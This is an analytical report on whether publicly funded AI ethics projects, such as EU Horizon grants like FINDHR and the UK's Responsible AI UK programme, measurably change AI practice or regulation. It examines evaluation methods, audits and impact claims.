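# Do Publicly Funded AI Ethics Projects Change How AI Is Built or Governed?

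## From research grant to changed AI: the steps and the proof needed

A publicly funded AI ethics project is research or development work that a government or the European Union pays for and that aims at Responsible AI (RAI), meaning AI systems that are fair, transparent, accountable, safe and respectful of privacy. Many projects call this aim "AI ethics" or "trustworthy AI". They mostly deliver guidelines, checklists, testing methods, software, training courses and advice to lawmakers, and seldom build commercial AI products. They rely on companies, public bodies and regulators to act on what they deliver.

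FINDHR, a project on software that sorts and ranks job applicants, is a fair example. Horizon Europe, the EU's current research funding programme, funded it from 2022 to 2025. *Fairness and Intersectional Non-Discrimination in Human Recommendation*, its entry in CORDIS, the EU's public database of funded research, lists about a dozen partners. Half are universities and research institutes. The others are two organisations that audit digital services, two companies with a stake in recruitment (Adevinta and the staffing firm Randstad) and two NGOs. Their results by April 2024 included a method for finding bias in recruitment systems, a protocol for monitoring such systems within EU law, a guide for product managers and developers, and a 30-hour course. *News from FINDHR* (2025), by WIDE+, one of the two NGOs, announces three later toolkits, one each for software developers, human resources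 staff and policymakers.

Two other EU projects are AIOLIA and AEQUITAS. AIOLIA, a group of twenty organisations under a Paris coordinator, is writing guidelines to help engineers apply the EU's AI Act. According to CORDIS's *Actionable guidelines for AI ethics*, it will teach them through lectures, podcasts, TikTok videos and a chatbot. AEQUITAS focused more on engineering, and CORDIS lists its outputs as a tool for running fairness experiments, a generator of synthetic data, new measures of bias and benchmark datasets. Both projects justify their grants by pointing to a gap between ethical principles and working methods. In June 2026 HaDEA (2026), an EU agency that manages research grants, announced a workshop where six more projects would discuss how to close it. Applicants have to describe a gap to win a grant, so these repeated claims of a gap don't show that the earlier money achieved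 nothing.

The EU is the largest funder in this account, but not the only one. National research councils pass state money to universities, as in the British programme Responsible AI UK, and some governments run institutes that do research themselves or award grants. A project can also have two public funders. AlgorithmWatch's *Just Hiring! How to Reduce Discrimination when Using Algorithms in Recruitment* names the Swiss government as a second funder of the organisation's work on FINDHR.

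Publicly funded projects need to be distinguished from two similar kinds of work. The first is RAI work paid for by companies and charitable foundations. A company's use of a checklist from its own ethics team is not evidence about the effect of public grants. A company can still be a partner in a public project, as Randstad was in FINDHR, because what matters is who pays for the project. The second is the work of expert groups that governments appoint to advise them, such as the High-Level Expert Group (HLEG) that the European Commission set up in 2018. Such a group has direct access to the officials who write rules, which a research consortium usually lacks, so crediting its influence to research grants would overstate the grants' effect.

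### The steps between grant and change

A research grant can change how AI affects people only through a series of steps. The table lists these steps for a project on hiring software, with the evidence that would show each one had happened.

| Step | What happens | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A funder pays a consortium | The grant agreement, an entry in a public database |
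| Output | The project publishes a guide, tool or course | The document or the code itself |
| Awareness | People outside the project learn that the output exists | Downloads, attendance lists, surveys of practitioners |
| Uptake | Someone outside the project uses the output | Completed forms, software logs, named users who can describe what they did |
| Changed practice or rule | A company alters its system or way of working, or a lawmaker alters a binding rule | Design records, test results from before and after, drafting papers that cite the project |
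| Changed outcome for people | Applicants fare differently | Rejection rates by group, error rates, complaints |

If each project had an even chance of clearing each of the five steps after the grant, only about three projects in a hundred would clear them all. Real steps are not independent, and a good project will beat those odds, but losses at each step explain how a long list of outputs can exist alongside very little change.

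De Jong, Barker and colleagues (2015) report in *Understanding societal impact through productive interactions* that evaluators have used "impact" to mean a product that somebody might use, the use itself, and the benefits that follow. Here it means only a change in an AI system, an organisation's practice or a binding rule that would not have happened without the project. Uptake alone does not meet this definition, because a company can fill in a checklist without changing anything.

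Funders ask about impact before any of this has happened. De Jong and Muhonen report in *Who benefits from ex-ante societal impact evaluation in the European funding arena?* that the impact section determined a third of a proposal's score in the societal challenges part of the EU's Horizon 2020 programme. In the 2014–2015 round, about half the proposals cleared the quality threshold, and only 10.7% of those won money. Such competition gives applicants a strong incentive to promise a lot. Winning a grant shows that reviewers found the promised impact plausible, but it doesn't show that the project achieved it.

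### Attribution, contribution and the counterfactual

Even when a change is well documented, its cause still has to be established. The usual terms for this come from the OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024). Attribution means ascribing a causal link between a change and a specific intervention, here the project, though the project need not be the only cause. Contribution is a looser term for the part the project played, alongside other factors, in producing a result. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the project. Evaluators cannot observe it, so they have to estimate it, for instance from a group the project did not reach.

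The OECD also lists ways a result can go beyond what would have happened without the project. The result may be larger or better, come sooner, happen in another place, reach other people, or be something that would not otherwise have happened. A project that brings a change forward by two years has had an effect, though a smaller one than if the change would never have happened without it.

A before-and-after comparison is not enough to show that a project caused a change, because other influences could explain it. The UK Government's *Magenta Book* (2026), its guidance for officials who evaluate policy, lists four: broader trends, coincidence, other interventions and selection bias. All four apply to AI ethics. Companies have been preparing for the AI Act, newspapers have reported biased systems, customers have put fairness clauses into contracts, and the firms that adopt an ethics tool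 are probably the ones that already cared about ethics.

The standard remedy is a comparison group. This works best when the intervention is distinct, its effect is large and quick, its participants are identifiable, and its start is staggered or random. Most AI ethics projects meet few of these conditions. They publish openly to everyone at once and often do not know who their users are. The main alternative is a theory-based evaluation, in which the evaluator writes down the steps by which the project should have produced the change, looks for evidence specific enough to test each one, and tries to rule out other explanations. This seldom yields a number, but it can give a well-supported answer if the documents exist. If the project kept no records, it can establish almost nothing.

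### An invented example: the hiring checklist

The following project and its figures are invented. A university consortium wins an EU grant, writes a fairness checklist for companies that build hiring software, and puts it online for free. Three years later, the consortium reports 5,000 downloads, 40 organisations that say they use the checklist, and 3 documented design changes.

The 5,000 downloads prove that the checklist exists and that people or programs downloaded it 5,000 times. They are weak evidence of awareness, because nobody may have opened the file. The total may also differ from the number of people who received it, since a student may download it three times and a compliance officer may download it once and email it to sixty colleagues.

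The 40 organisations are better evidence, if only because an evaluator can contact them. But "We use it" may mean that one engineer filled in the checklist once, or that no product ships without it, and a company that wants to look responsible has a motive to say yes. The evaluator should also check how many of the 40 belong to the consortium, because uptake means use by outsiders. If 12 do, uptake falls to 28. The count could also be too low, since some companies may use the checklist without telling anybody.

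The three design changes are the results furthest along the chain, and each raises the question of what the company would have done without the checklist. Suppose the first company stopped feeding applicants' postcodes into its ranking model, and its design record cites a question on the checklist. The second added human review of rejections, which a contract with a large customer already required. The third moved its bias tests from after launch to before, which it had planned to do the following year. The checklist probably caused the first change, had no effect on the second and brought the third forward by a year. Other changes may have gone unrecorded, so the true impact could be larger or smaller than three changes.

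Suppose a comparison group of 40 similar companies never saw the checklist, and none of them made any such change. The difference of three to zero could still be luck. If the checklist had no effect and three changes fell at random among the 80 companies, all three would land in the checklist group about 12% of the time. Even a wider gap would not show that the checklist caused the changes, because the 40 users chose it themselves. A better design would have recruited 80 willing companies at the outset, given the checklist to a randomly chosen half, kept it from the rest for a year and collected the same records from all. The consortium would have had to plan that before publishing.

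None of the three numbers measures the last step, whether applicants were treated more fairly. To find that out, somebody would have to compare who was rejected before and after the change. Dropping postcodes may have little effect if other data in an application carry the same information. But if that one company screens two million people a year, its change could have a larger effect than everything the other 39 organisations did.

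### When success means fewer users

The example assumes that more use is better. There is a decent case for use as one measure of success. Adoption is observable, it allows rough comparison between projects, and taxpayers can reasonably expect somebody to use a tool they paid for. But the measure is biased, because a checklist with no awkward questions will probably find more users than one that might delay a product.

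The rival measure starts from critical research, which asks whether a system should exist at all. Researchers who study visa or policing software may conclude that nobody should use it. On this view, a project succeeds if it changes the terms of public debate or if a system is never built. *Ethical funding for trustworthy AI* (Gardner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes British systems that were suspended or withdrawn around August 2020. The government suspended an algorithm for sorting visa applications after a legal challenge, and several councils withdrew child welfare algorithms. On the advice of its ethics committee, West Midlands Police suspended a system for predicting serious violence, which was part of a £10 million programme funded by the Home Office.

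An adoption count would miss these cases or record them as losses. The police case is easy to trace because an identifiable body gave advice and the force followed it. But that body was an ethics committee, not a funded research project. To credit a funded project, an evaluator would also have to trace the advice to a study the committee relied on.

The weak point of the critical measure is that it counts influence on debate, which almost any project can claim and no finding would refute. Systems that were never built are also hard to document, since there may be no records of them. The strict sense of impact is a workable middle course. It covers both cancelled and redesigned systems, but counts a shift in debate only once it affects a decision.

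### Productive interactions

Some specialists in research policy doubt that impact follows a chain of steps. In *Productive interactions*, van den Akker, Spaapen and Maes reject the view that knowledge moves in a line from laboratory to society, and say impact results from an open network of continuing contacts. This approach goes back to *Introducing 'productive interactions' in social impact assessment*, in which Spaapen and van Drooge (2011) argue that evaluators should study the contacts between researchers and other people, because impact often comes long after the research and has many causes. They distinguish direct contact between people, indirect contact through texts or objects, and financial contact through money or contributions in kind.

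De Jong and colleagues define productive interactions as encounters in which researchers and stakeholders develop and use knowledge that is academically sound and socially valuable. In FINDHR, a meeting between a university team and Randstad staff would be a direct interaction, and a developer reading the project's guide would be an indirect one. The research has an impact when stakeholders change their attitudes, opinions or behaviour because of it.

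Contacts are a practical measure because a funder can check them during a three-year grant, whereas in one of the computing projects that de Jong and colleagues reconstructed, basic research took ten years to reach society. Their evidence that contacts lead to impact is suggestive at best. They interviewed about thirty people connected with a British research programme and a Dutch computer science department, only eight of them stakeholders, and selected four project histories to illustrate different patterns. One of the four projects had identified its audience from the start but had no demonstrated societal impact. The study had no comparison projects without such contacts, so it cannot establish how much contacts raise the odds of impact.

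Evaluators may also end up just counting meetings. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Productive interactions/SIAMPI* notes that the method has no how-to guide, so analysts must decide even the time span themselves. Productive interactions are most useful as links in a causal story. If the invented consortium had minutes of a session in which engineers from the postcode company tried out a draft, its claim to credit for that first design change would be much stronger. The minutes would not help show that the 5,000 anonymous downloads led to any change.

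### The kinds of evidence

Anyone asking whether public money for AI ethics has changed anything has seven kinds of evidence to draw on. Their main weaknesses differ.

- Programme evaluations and audits cover thousands of projects at a time, so a handful on AI ethics vanishes into the average.
- Funders' own records come from people with an interest in good news.
- Traced cases follow one project into a rule or a product, and researchers are likelier to trace the projects that got somewhere.
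- Toolkit reviews count published tools and published tests, and miss whatever companies do in private.
- Trials can separate an effect from luck, usually for a single tool in a few teams over a short period.
- Surveys and interviews of practitioners depend on memory and candour, and on who agrees to answer.
- Patents and company reports contain only what a firm chose or had to write down: it may cite a project it never used, or use one it never cites.

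## Evaluations and audits of the EU's research programmes

The EU funds much of its research through multi-year framework programmes. Horizon 2020 ran from 2014 to 2020, had a budget of €75.6 billion and funded almost 35,000 projects. Its successor, Horizon Europe, runs from 2021 to 2027. The European Commission, the EU's executive, evaluates each programme, and the European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, has audited AI spending under both. These reviews report extensively on publications, patents and jobs, and to a lesser extent on whether anybody uses project results. None of their indicators measures whether an AI ethics project changed what a company or a regulator does. The reviews show how well the programmes as a whole spread their results, and how little the Commission knew about its AI projects in particular.

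### The budget line for science and society

Horizon 2020's Science with and for Society line had €462 million, about 0.6% of the programme. It was the main line for responsible research and innovation (RRI), the EU policy of building ethics, public engagement, openness and gender equality into funded research. Researchers submitted close to 2,000 proposals to it. In the last call, the Commission selected 35 of 262 proposals and gave them €55.7 million, about €1.6 million each. *Horizon 2020 funds 35 new projects to bring science and society closer* (European Commission, 2020) lists citizen science, open science, ethics and gender equality among their subjects. The line was not about AI, though projects on any of these subjects could involve it.

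Horizon 2020's Science with and for Society (SwafS) funding line continued an earlier one, Science in Society. The consultancy Technopolis (2012) evaluated the earlier line and grouped its work into the governance of science (including ethics and public engagement), the place of women and young people in research, and communication with the rest of society. The emphasis was similar at the end of Horizon 2020. ERRIN's *Commission publishes SwafS recommendations for Horizon Europe*, a notice from a Brussels network of regions, describes the Commission's report on SwafS's achievements as covering science education, careers, gender equality and institutional change. The recommendations concerned recruiting new talent into science and pairing scientific excellence with social responsibility. Neither the evaluation nor the notice offers much evidence of how ethics guidelines affect software.

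Horizon Europe has no equivalent line. It was dropped in favour of mainstreaming, the idea that every project should attend to ethics and the public, which makes a separate budget unnecessary. This argument has some merit, since a line with 0.6% of the money has little influence over the rest. But Horizon 2020 had already tried mainstreaming alongside the line. RRI was one of fifteen "cross-cutting issues" that all parts of the programme were supposed to take up, which also included climate change, the involvement of small companies, researchers' mobility and cooperation with countries outside the EU.

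*Improve alignment of research policy and societal values* (Novitzky et al., *Science*, 2020) found that Horizon 2020 had not consistently integrated the elements of responsible research and innovation (RRI), which include ethics and public engagement. The number of themes is probably part of the reason. An applicant with fifteen themes to mention in limited space will give most of them a sentence, and a reviewer will seldom reject good science for saying too little about one of them.

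The Commission has since used a stronger incentive to address a related problem. Its evaluators found that projects had integrated the social sciences and humanities unevenly, and Horizon Europe now lowers a proposal's score if it neglects these disciplines where they are relevant, which applicants notice more than a general aspiration.

Mainstreaming also makes evidence harder to gather. Technopolis could evaluate Science in Society because it had a budget and a list of projects. Once the same aims are spread over thousands of grants, nobody can identify the spending on them.

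### What the two programme evaluations measured

The European Commission published *Ex-post evaluation of Horizon 2020*, its final evaluation of the programme, in January 2024, along with a shorter report to the Parliament and the Council. The evaluation draws on more than 1,000 interviews, a survey of successful and unsuccessful applicants, 1,818 replies to a public consultation, and twelve studies by outside experts, one of them on the cross-cutting issues. Its programme data stop at 1 January 2023, when 41% of the projects were still running.

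The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal reviewer, gave the draft evaluation of Horizon 2020 a negative opinion in June 2023 and a positive one in October. According to the corrected annexes, reissued as the European Commission's *Ex-post evaluation of Horizon 2020* (2025), the Board still asked the Commission to re-examine some assumed causal links when it gave the positive opinion. In early December 2025 the Commission corrected calculations in three tables of the annexes, and six days later it reissued them to fix a reference year and some figure numbers. Neither correction changes the findings on how results spread.

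Horizon 2020 required grant holders only to make their best efforts to spread and exploit their results, and practice varied. In health research, 53.4% of projects reported any dissemination activity. One analysis of publications concluded that results from food, energy, transport and climate research had not reached scientists and policymakers to a satisfactory degree, though another found satisfactory levels of dissemination in certain fields. Grant holders said they had particular trouble reaching policymakers and end users, and worried about money, skills and what would happen to the knowledge after the project closed. The European Commission thought weak dissemination might contribute to the "scant uptake" of Horizon 2020 findings.

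None of these figures is about AI ethics, so how far they carry over is a matter of judgement. Grant holders struggled to reach policymakers and end users, who are the main audience for AI ethics guidelines, so ethics projects may have the same difficulty. However, the evaluators attribute some of the silence to business-oriented projects, which often keep their findings private to protect a product. That reason doesn't apply to a free toolkit, so ethics projects may well publicise their work more than average. This would help with awareness, though not necessarily with uptake.

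The public consultation is weaker evidence. Of those who answered, 69% said scientific publications had helped to a great extent in spreading and using results, and 62% said the same of workshops and other events. Judging by the counts printed beside the percentages, about 900 of the 1,818 respondents came from research or academia and roughly 300 from companies, and academics naturally find academic publications helpful. The answers don't show whether or how a product manager at a recruitment firm hears about a fairness test.

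The Commission used much better methods when it evaluated economic effects. Its evaluators compared companies that won grants with companies whose good proposals went unfunded, following both for up to five years before and after they applied. The funded companies increased employment by about 20% more and revenue by about 30% more. Another analysis compared researchers on either side of the funding threshold for grants from the European Research Council, which funds basic science. Grants raised the quantity and quality of publications for up to nine years in some fields, but the gain appeared among the top-ranked winners. Researchers who narrowly won a grant did about as well as those who narrowly missed one.

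The same design could be used to study ethics. Horizon 2020 turned down a great many high-quality proposals and would have needed another €159 billion to fund them all. Some of the rejected consortia must have included companies and proposed work on fair or transparent AI. An evaluator could have asked the companies in both rejected and winning consortia which bias tests they ran three years later and what they changed as a result. Winners and near-winners would still differ a little, but far less than toolkit users differ from everybody else. The Commission compared jobs, revenue and publications, but not ethical practice.

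The headline figure for value for money does not help either. The Commission estimated that each euro of cost would yield about five euros of benefit, using the forecast gain in GDP up to 2040 as a proxy for all benefits. It took the forecast from economic models that used data on the programme's spending. A fairness guide that persuaded a company to withdraw a discriminatory system might be worth a great deal to the people the system had rejected, but it would barely affect GDP. If the company lost sales, the effect on GDP might even be negative.

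In its *Ex post evaluation of Horizon 2020* (2024), a report to the Parliament and the Council, the European Commission admitted that its monitoring had been too narrow and its indicators too weak to capture societal impact. It did list ten areas where it saw a significant contribution, from rare diseases to sustainable fishing, but AI ethics is not among them. The closest is "human-centric industrial technologies", with safe and user-friendly robots as the example. The report cites AI itself as a scientific success, for its use in predicting the structure of proteins.

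The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Horizon Europe Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2025) covers 2021 to 2024 and follows nine "key impact pathways", such as creating new knowledge, creating jobs and strengthening the uptake of research in society. The sixth, on uptake in society, comes closest to continuing the old line's aims, and one annex deals with how projects engaged citizens and end users. No pathway concerns the ethics of a technology. Ethics appears once in the chapter headings, for the ethics appraisal, which is the EU's check of ethical issues in a proposal and, where needed, in the running project. The appraisal is listed among the measures to simplify the programme, with lump-sum funding and the blind evaluation of proposals. Nineteen of the 29 annexes evaluate individual partnerships, including those on chips and supercomputing, and none is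 about AI ethics.

The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Horizon Europe Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2025) is also limited by its timing. It came out in April 2025, and the Commission had said in 2024 that it would assess results from the first Horizon Europe grants as they ended, starting in 2025–2026. A corrected version published in December 2025 only added some missing words and fixed a wrong year.

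### Finding the AI projects

Evaluators need a list of publicly funded AI projects before they can assess what the money did for AI ethics. The European Court of Auditors found that no reliable list existed for Horizon 2020 when it set out to check the EU's AI spending. It instead searched the project titles in the Commission's grant data for key terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "deep learning", as it describes in *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024).

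By the auditors' count, the EU invested €1.4 billion in AI research and innovation between 2018 and 2020, close to its target of €1.5 billion. About €0.2 billion of that went to countries outside the EU. The auditors again counted €1.4 billion for 2021 and 2022. This was €0.6 billion short of the target, mainly because the EU adopted Horizon Europe late and signed very few AI grants in 2021.

A search of titles is a reasonable stopgap, but it could miss the projects at issue here. The full title of the hiring project FINDHR, "Fairness and Intersectional Non-Discrimination in Human Recommendation", contains none of the three terms the auditors give as examples. Projects on fairness, transparency or accountability often have titles that mention the value but not the technology. The search could also wrongly include projects, such as one that has "machine learning" in its title but uses it only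 to sort images of crops.

The Commission replied that calls for proposals in 2021 and 2022 had mobilised more than €3 billion for AI, over twice what the auditors found for those years. Part of the gap arises because the auditors counted grants already signed, while the Commission counted money in calls. Part may come from the definition of an AI project, since Horizon Europe has a tagging system that Horizon 2020 lacked, and the Commission uses it to tag the use of AI in every part of the programme. Because the estimates of total AI funding differ so much, any estimate of the share spent on ethics would be very rough.

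The CORDIS database does not reliably identify AI projects. An algorithm assigns each project to fields of science, and grant holders can review the result, but the Commission gave them no guidance on when a project counts as AI. The auditors sampled ten completed AI projects and found that CORDIS had tagged only five as AI. The EU also funded three efforts to classify AI, which were not coordinated with each other. One was part of VISION, a Horizon 2020 project meant to coordinate the EU's networks of AI research centres. The European Institute of Innovation and Technology funded another, and the Commission's in-house research service carried out the third.

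The European AI & Society Fund's *How Public Money is Shaping the Future Direction of AI* examines the EU's calls for proposals. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, did the analysis for the Fund, which pools money from foundations to support civil society's work on AI. Only 30.3% of the AI-related calls between 2007 and 2020 mentioned trustworthiness, privacy or ethics. Eticas concluded that the EU treated these as separate subjects of study when it could have built them into every AI call.

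The 30.3% figure is a useful measure of what the Commission asked for but a poor measure of what researchers did. A project can take privacy seriously under a call that never mentions it, and another can copy the word "trustworthy" into its proposal and do nothing about it. Most of the period also came before the EU adopted its AI strategy in 2018. The Fund supports civil society organisations, so it has a stake in another finding, that the EU does not involve them in designing its programmes. That is a reason to check the numbers, and readers can do so because Eticas published its dataset. Eticas did this because the lack of accessible data had been one of its main obstacles.

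The two analyses differ on who received the money. Eticas found that 73% of the money available from Horizon 2020 and its predecessor went to universities and research organisations. The auditors found that 43.9% of AI grants in two of Horizon 2020's three main parts went to for-profit companies, about the same share as for all grants in those parts. Both findings can be right because they cover different years and different parts of the programmes. Who received the money matters for ethics work because companies in a consortium can change a product directly, while a consortium of universities has to persuade someone else to do it.

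### After the grant ends

The auditors also found that the Commission closely monitored whether project members planned to use and publicise their results, but only until the grant ended. Horizon 2020 grant agreements did not require grant holders to report whether they eventually succeeded in doing so, so the Commission had no systematic information about this. Grant holders also did not have to add results to CORDIS after a project ended, although most results exist only by then and any uptake by outsiders would mostly come later.

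One of the auditors' examples is a cybersecurity project for self-driving cars that ran from 2019 to 2022. Its plan for exploiting the results was about eight pages long in the proposal, 47 in the interim version and 117 in the final one. No commercial use followed, and the Commission had no evidence that the work had continued in any form. The plan evidently met the Commission's requirements, but it was not evidence of demand for the product.

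Eticas had reached the same conclusion in a different way. According to the European AI & Society Fund, the EU spent considerable time monitoring and evaluating projects, but it checked whether they had fulfilled their contracts rather than what they had achieved, and it did not assess the social and economic impact of the AI projects it funded. Under this kind of oversight, an ethics project that delivers a toolkit on time counts as a success, whether or not anyone uses it.

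The auditors had one measure of results, patents, and AI grants did worse on it than Horizon 2020 grants as a whole. Patents are a poor measure of ethics work, because researchers who write a public checklist have nothing to patent, and those who want their work to be useful would normally give it away. The lack of results for the large networks of AI research centres is more telling. The audit lists the subjects, dates and grants of TAILOR, a €12 million network on trustworthy AI, and ELSA, a €7.4 million one on secure and safe AI, but gives no results for either. The audit was more about growth and investment than ethics, although the auditors noted in passing that Horizon 2020 had no rules on ethical AI.

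The auditors recommended three changes relevant to these gaps: that the Commission tag AI spending in the same way across the whole EU budget, set AI-specific targets and indicators, and follow up on results after projects end. The European Commission (2024) rejected the first two and accepted the third.

The Commission's main argument against tagging AI spending across the budget was the administrative burden. An agreement between the EU institutions names climate, biodiversity and gender equality, but not AI, as the priorities to track across the budget. Adding AI would mean new legal provisions and more paperwork for grant holders and member states. This is a serious objection for the whole budget, which includes funds that national governments manage. It is much weaker for research grants, because the Commission already tags AI in Horizon Europe and relied on those tags to defend its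 spending record.

The Commission argued that AI-specific indicators might not suit a technology that changes so fast. But it noted in the same reply that three of the fourteen main indicators of Digital Europe, its programme for bringing digital technology to businesses and the public, are about AI. They measure co-investment in testing facilities, use of those facilities and the resulting uptake of AI. So AI indicators are evidently workable, though none of these three concerns ethics.

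The Commission promised more follow-up. It would send grant holders a questionnaire one to four years after a grant ended, asking which results they had exploited, were still working to exploit or had abandoned. Horizon Europe also requires projects to list unexploited results on a public platform one year after the grant ends. Both measures improve on Horizon 2020, although the questionnaire relies on grant holders' own answers.

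In the Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions on the European Court of Auditors' Special Report No 08/2024* (2024), ministers sided with the Commission on the burden of monitoring, asking for more effort to exploit and commercialise results rather than more monitoring. They agreed that measurable targets were needed, and invited the Commission to consider whether AI-specific indicators were necessary. They also backed the questionnaire, "in particular" for projects aimed at market uptake. If the Commission follows that emphasis, the projects least likely to receive careful follow-up are those that produce guidelines or advice for regulators.

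Two years later, Warso and Keseru (2026) found in *From Frameworks to Factories*, a report for the digital policy group Open Future, that the EU still had no consistent method for tagging AI-related spending. They add that earlier AI funding is hard to trace because, until the early 2020s, funders tended to file projects under "machine learning", "computer vision" or "natural language processing", labels they have since replaced with "AI". A rise in AI projects over time may therefore partly reflect the change of labels. The Commission had promised to monitor its AI plan together with the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's reporting on research mostly covers what governments have set up. It reports, for instance, that more than half of the member states have large national AI research centres.

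Warso and Keseru also write that EU policy language has moved from ethics, rights and transparency towards competitiveness, sovereignty and simpler rules, and that funding is moving towards computing infrastructure. Officials therefore have less reason to pay for a retrospective study of the ethics projects, which makes one less likely.

### Missing data and missing effects

None of this proves that the AI ethics projects achieved nothing. The lack of a recorded effect is evidence against an effect only to the extent that somebody would have recorded it if it had occurred.

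If the Commission's follow-up reports no changes in company practice, that is strong evidence that the EU's AI ethics projects failed only if the follow-up would probably have detected such changes. Suppose the projects were equally likely to have changed practice in a fair number of companies or not, and the follow-up reports no changes. If it would detect such changes 80% of the time, the probability that they happened falls from 50% to about 17%. If it would detect them only 5% of the time, the probability falls to about 49%. The auditors' findings put Horizon 2020's detection rate near 5% or lower, because the Commission had no complete list of AI projects and did not collect results after projects ended.

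An early count can miss many of the patents that a research programme eventually produces. When the Commission evaluated the programme before Horizon 2020, grant holders had reported 2,266 applications for patents and other intellectual property. By January 2023 the number was 6,328. Some of the rise comes from including grants that the first count had left out, but the number more than doubled even without them. Patents are also easier to count than a change such as a company quietly dropping a variable from its hiring model after reading a guide, because each patent leaves a dated public record.

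The Commission found little uptake across Horizon 2020 as a whole. Where data on AI ethics projects are missing, it is reasonable to start by assuming that they did no better than the rest, rather than assuming success. Some will have done much better, and a few successes could justify the spending on all the others, but a programme-wide average does not show which projects those were.

The gap would be fairly easy to narrow. The Commission already plans to write to grant holders one to four years after a grant ends. For AI ethics projects, the questionnaire could ask which organisations outside the consortium used the results, and request any document that records what those organisations changed. Evaluators could then phone a sample of them.

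## What national programmes report about their own impact

National programmes are easier to follow than the EU's scattered AI projects, because each has a name, a budget and staff who publish its results. Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), for example, is a network of British universities led from Southampton. It does its own research and awards grants to other teams.

UKRI (UK Research and Innovation), the country's largest public funder of research, committed £31 million to Responsible AI UK (RAi UK) at the programme's launch in 2023. UKRI added £4 million a year later for the programme's biggest projects and two smaller ones, according to its *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances*. RAi UK's annual report for 2023–24, *Vision to Reality*, therefore gives the budget as £35 million. *Responsible AI UK*, a web page from the programme's partner King's College London, gives the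 original £31 million.

The programme has five divisions: research, skills, public engagement and policy, equity, and coordination of the wider field. Academics run it, but they held more than 20 roundtables with companies, charities and officials before choosing research themes, and a board of industry advisers comments on the work's relevance. Three "keystone" projects receive about £3.5 million each. PROBabLE Futures studies AI in policing and the courts, AdSoLve works on the limits of large language models in medicine and law, and PHAWM develops ways for people without technical training to audit AI systems.

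### How Researchfish produces the figures

By August 2025, RAi UK's researchers had recorded 157 publications, 103 collaborations, 432 engagement activities and 36 influences on policy in Researchfish, an online system where British grant holders list what their grants have produced. RAi UK's annual report (2025) presents these figures as a measure of "significant real-world impact". Publications are outputs, and engagement activities are at best evidence of awareness. Only the 36 influences on policy sound like impact in the strict sense, so it matters what grant holders may enter under that heading.

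The grant holder first chooses a type of influence from a list. The version in Research Councils UK's *Research Outcomes Common Question Set* (2014) has ten types, including citation in a policy document, membership of a guidance committee, participation in a national consultation, evidence to a government review and influence on the training of practitioners or researchers. None of the ten requires a rule to have changed. The grant holder then gives the year, the geographical reach and any impacts that followed. An entry still counts as an influence on policy if the answer for impacts is "No impacts yet" or "Not known".

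UKRI publishes these entries, and they vary widely. Those listed under policy influence include a new master's tutorial on obesity and diabetes, and a study of pesticides and bees that, according to its researcher, helped trigger the inquiry that led to an EU-wide moratorium. Neither is about AI, but each would count once in a total like the one RAi UK published.

UKRI's *Reporting your project's outcomes* allows grant holders to attribute one record to several projects. Several leaders of RAi UK also ran an earlier programme, Trustworthy Autonomous Systems, so a single committee appearance could count for both. Williams (2019), an evaluation manager at the UK's social science research council, found evidence of high-quality influence in the policy entries in Researchfish. He also found that grant holders reported similar outputs in different or duplicate ways and varied greatly in how much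 effort they put into reporting. Uneven reporting can lower totals as well as raise them, since a busy researcher may never record their most important meeting.

The publication count has a similar problem. The list on RAi UK's *PROBabLE Futures* page covers the whole programme. It includes reviews of pain after robotic urological surgery and of environmental sustainability in urology, apparently because one of the programme's leaders is a professor of surgery. It also includes an AI guideline from 2022, the year before the programme began, so RAi UK cannot have funded it.

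Citations in policy documents offer a measure of impact that doesn't depend on grant holders' reports. An analysis on the blog of Overton, a company that tracks these citations, found that policy documents had cited 4.8% of the papers funded by the engineering research council, one of RAi UK's backers. At that rate, they would cite seven or eight of the 157 publications. The true number could be higher, because RAi UK also publishes law and social science, which lawmakers probably find easier to use. According to the analysis, citations may also be a poor measure of what engineering research does for society.

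From 2026, UKRI has replaced the section on engagement activities that researchers filled in with a new question on public engagement, so RAi UK's largest figure will have no direct successor. Grant holders cannot attribute an answer to UKRI's own additional questions to several grants (UKRI, 2026), which should remove some double counting. For one of those questions, they write a narrative of impact, which is much more useful to an evaluator than a total, provided that it names the organisation that changed something.

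### What the policy claims amount to

RAi UK's annual report gives the number of its policy influences but does not list them. However, the programme describes many of its dealings with government elsewhere in the report and on its website. These fall into four groups: consultation responses, advice, changes to guidance and changes to rules.

Consultation responses are the easiest to document. RAi UK's *Reports* page holds fifteen, on subjects from copyright to criminal sentencing, and PROBabLE Futures wrote seven. If researchers counted every response from before August 2025, consultation responses could make up about a third of the 36 influences. Anyone may answer most public consultations, so a response alone doesn't show that researchers influenced policy. Showing an effect would require comparing the government's draft with its final text and finding a change that the researchers recommended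 and few others did.

Advice is a step further, because somebody in government has usually asked for it or agreed to hear it. In July 2025 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights opened an inquiry into AI. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI Written Evidence*, the researchers told the committee that the government's AI plan focused mostly on innovation and lacked a robust approach to protecting human rights. The transcript from UK Parliament (2025) lists Sarah Kiden, a research fellow at RAi UK, as one of three witnesses that October. This shows that the committee heard the argument, but not that the argument changed its conclusions, which the government doesn't have to follow.

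The impact of other advice depends on decisions not yet made. A project at Sheffield Hallam University wrote guidance and an assessment tool for police use of AI, and presented them to a Cabinet Office minister in May 2025. RAi UK reports that the minister started discussions about adopting them and that five police forces were reviewing the guidance. An evaluator would want to know how many of the five went on to use it.

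The best example of a project changing guidance is the checklist for responsible AI in policing that PROBabLE Futures wrote with the National Police Chiefs' Council. By the project's account, the College of Policing, which sets professional standards for the police, published the checklist alongside new technology guidance and sent it to every UK force. The project also responded to the College's 2024 consultation on data ethics, so the documents needed to trace its influence probably exist.

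Even here, the evidence shows only that the checklist was distributed. It is advice to forces, and nothing in the project's account shows that a force rejected or altered a system because of it. In June 2026 the project launched a map of 70 AI tools that criminal justice bodies in England and Wales were using, trying out or developing. The project concluded that adoption was outpacing governance and that human oversight too often existed in name only. Sending the checklist to every force had not solved the problem a year or so later, but this doesn't prove that the checklist failed, because many of the tools may be older than the checklist and forces have had little time to apply it.

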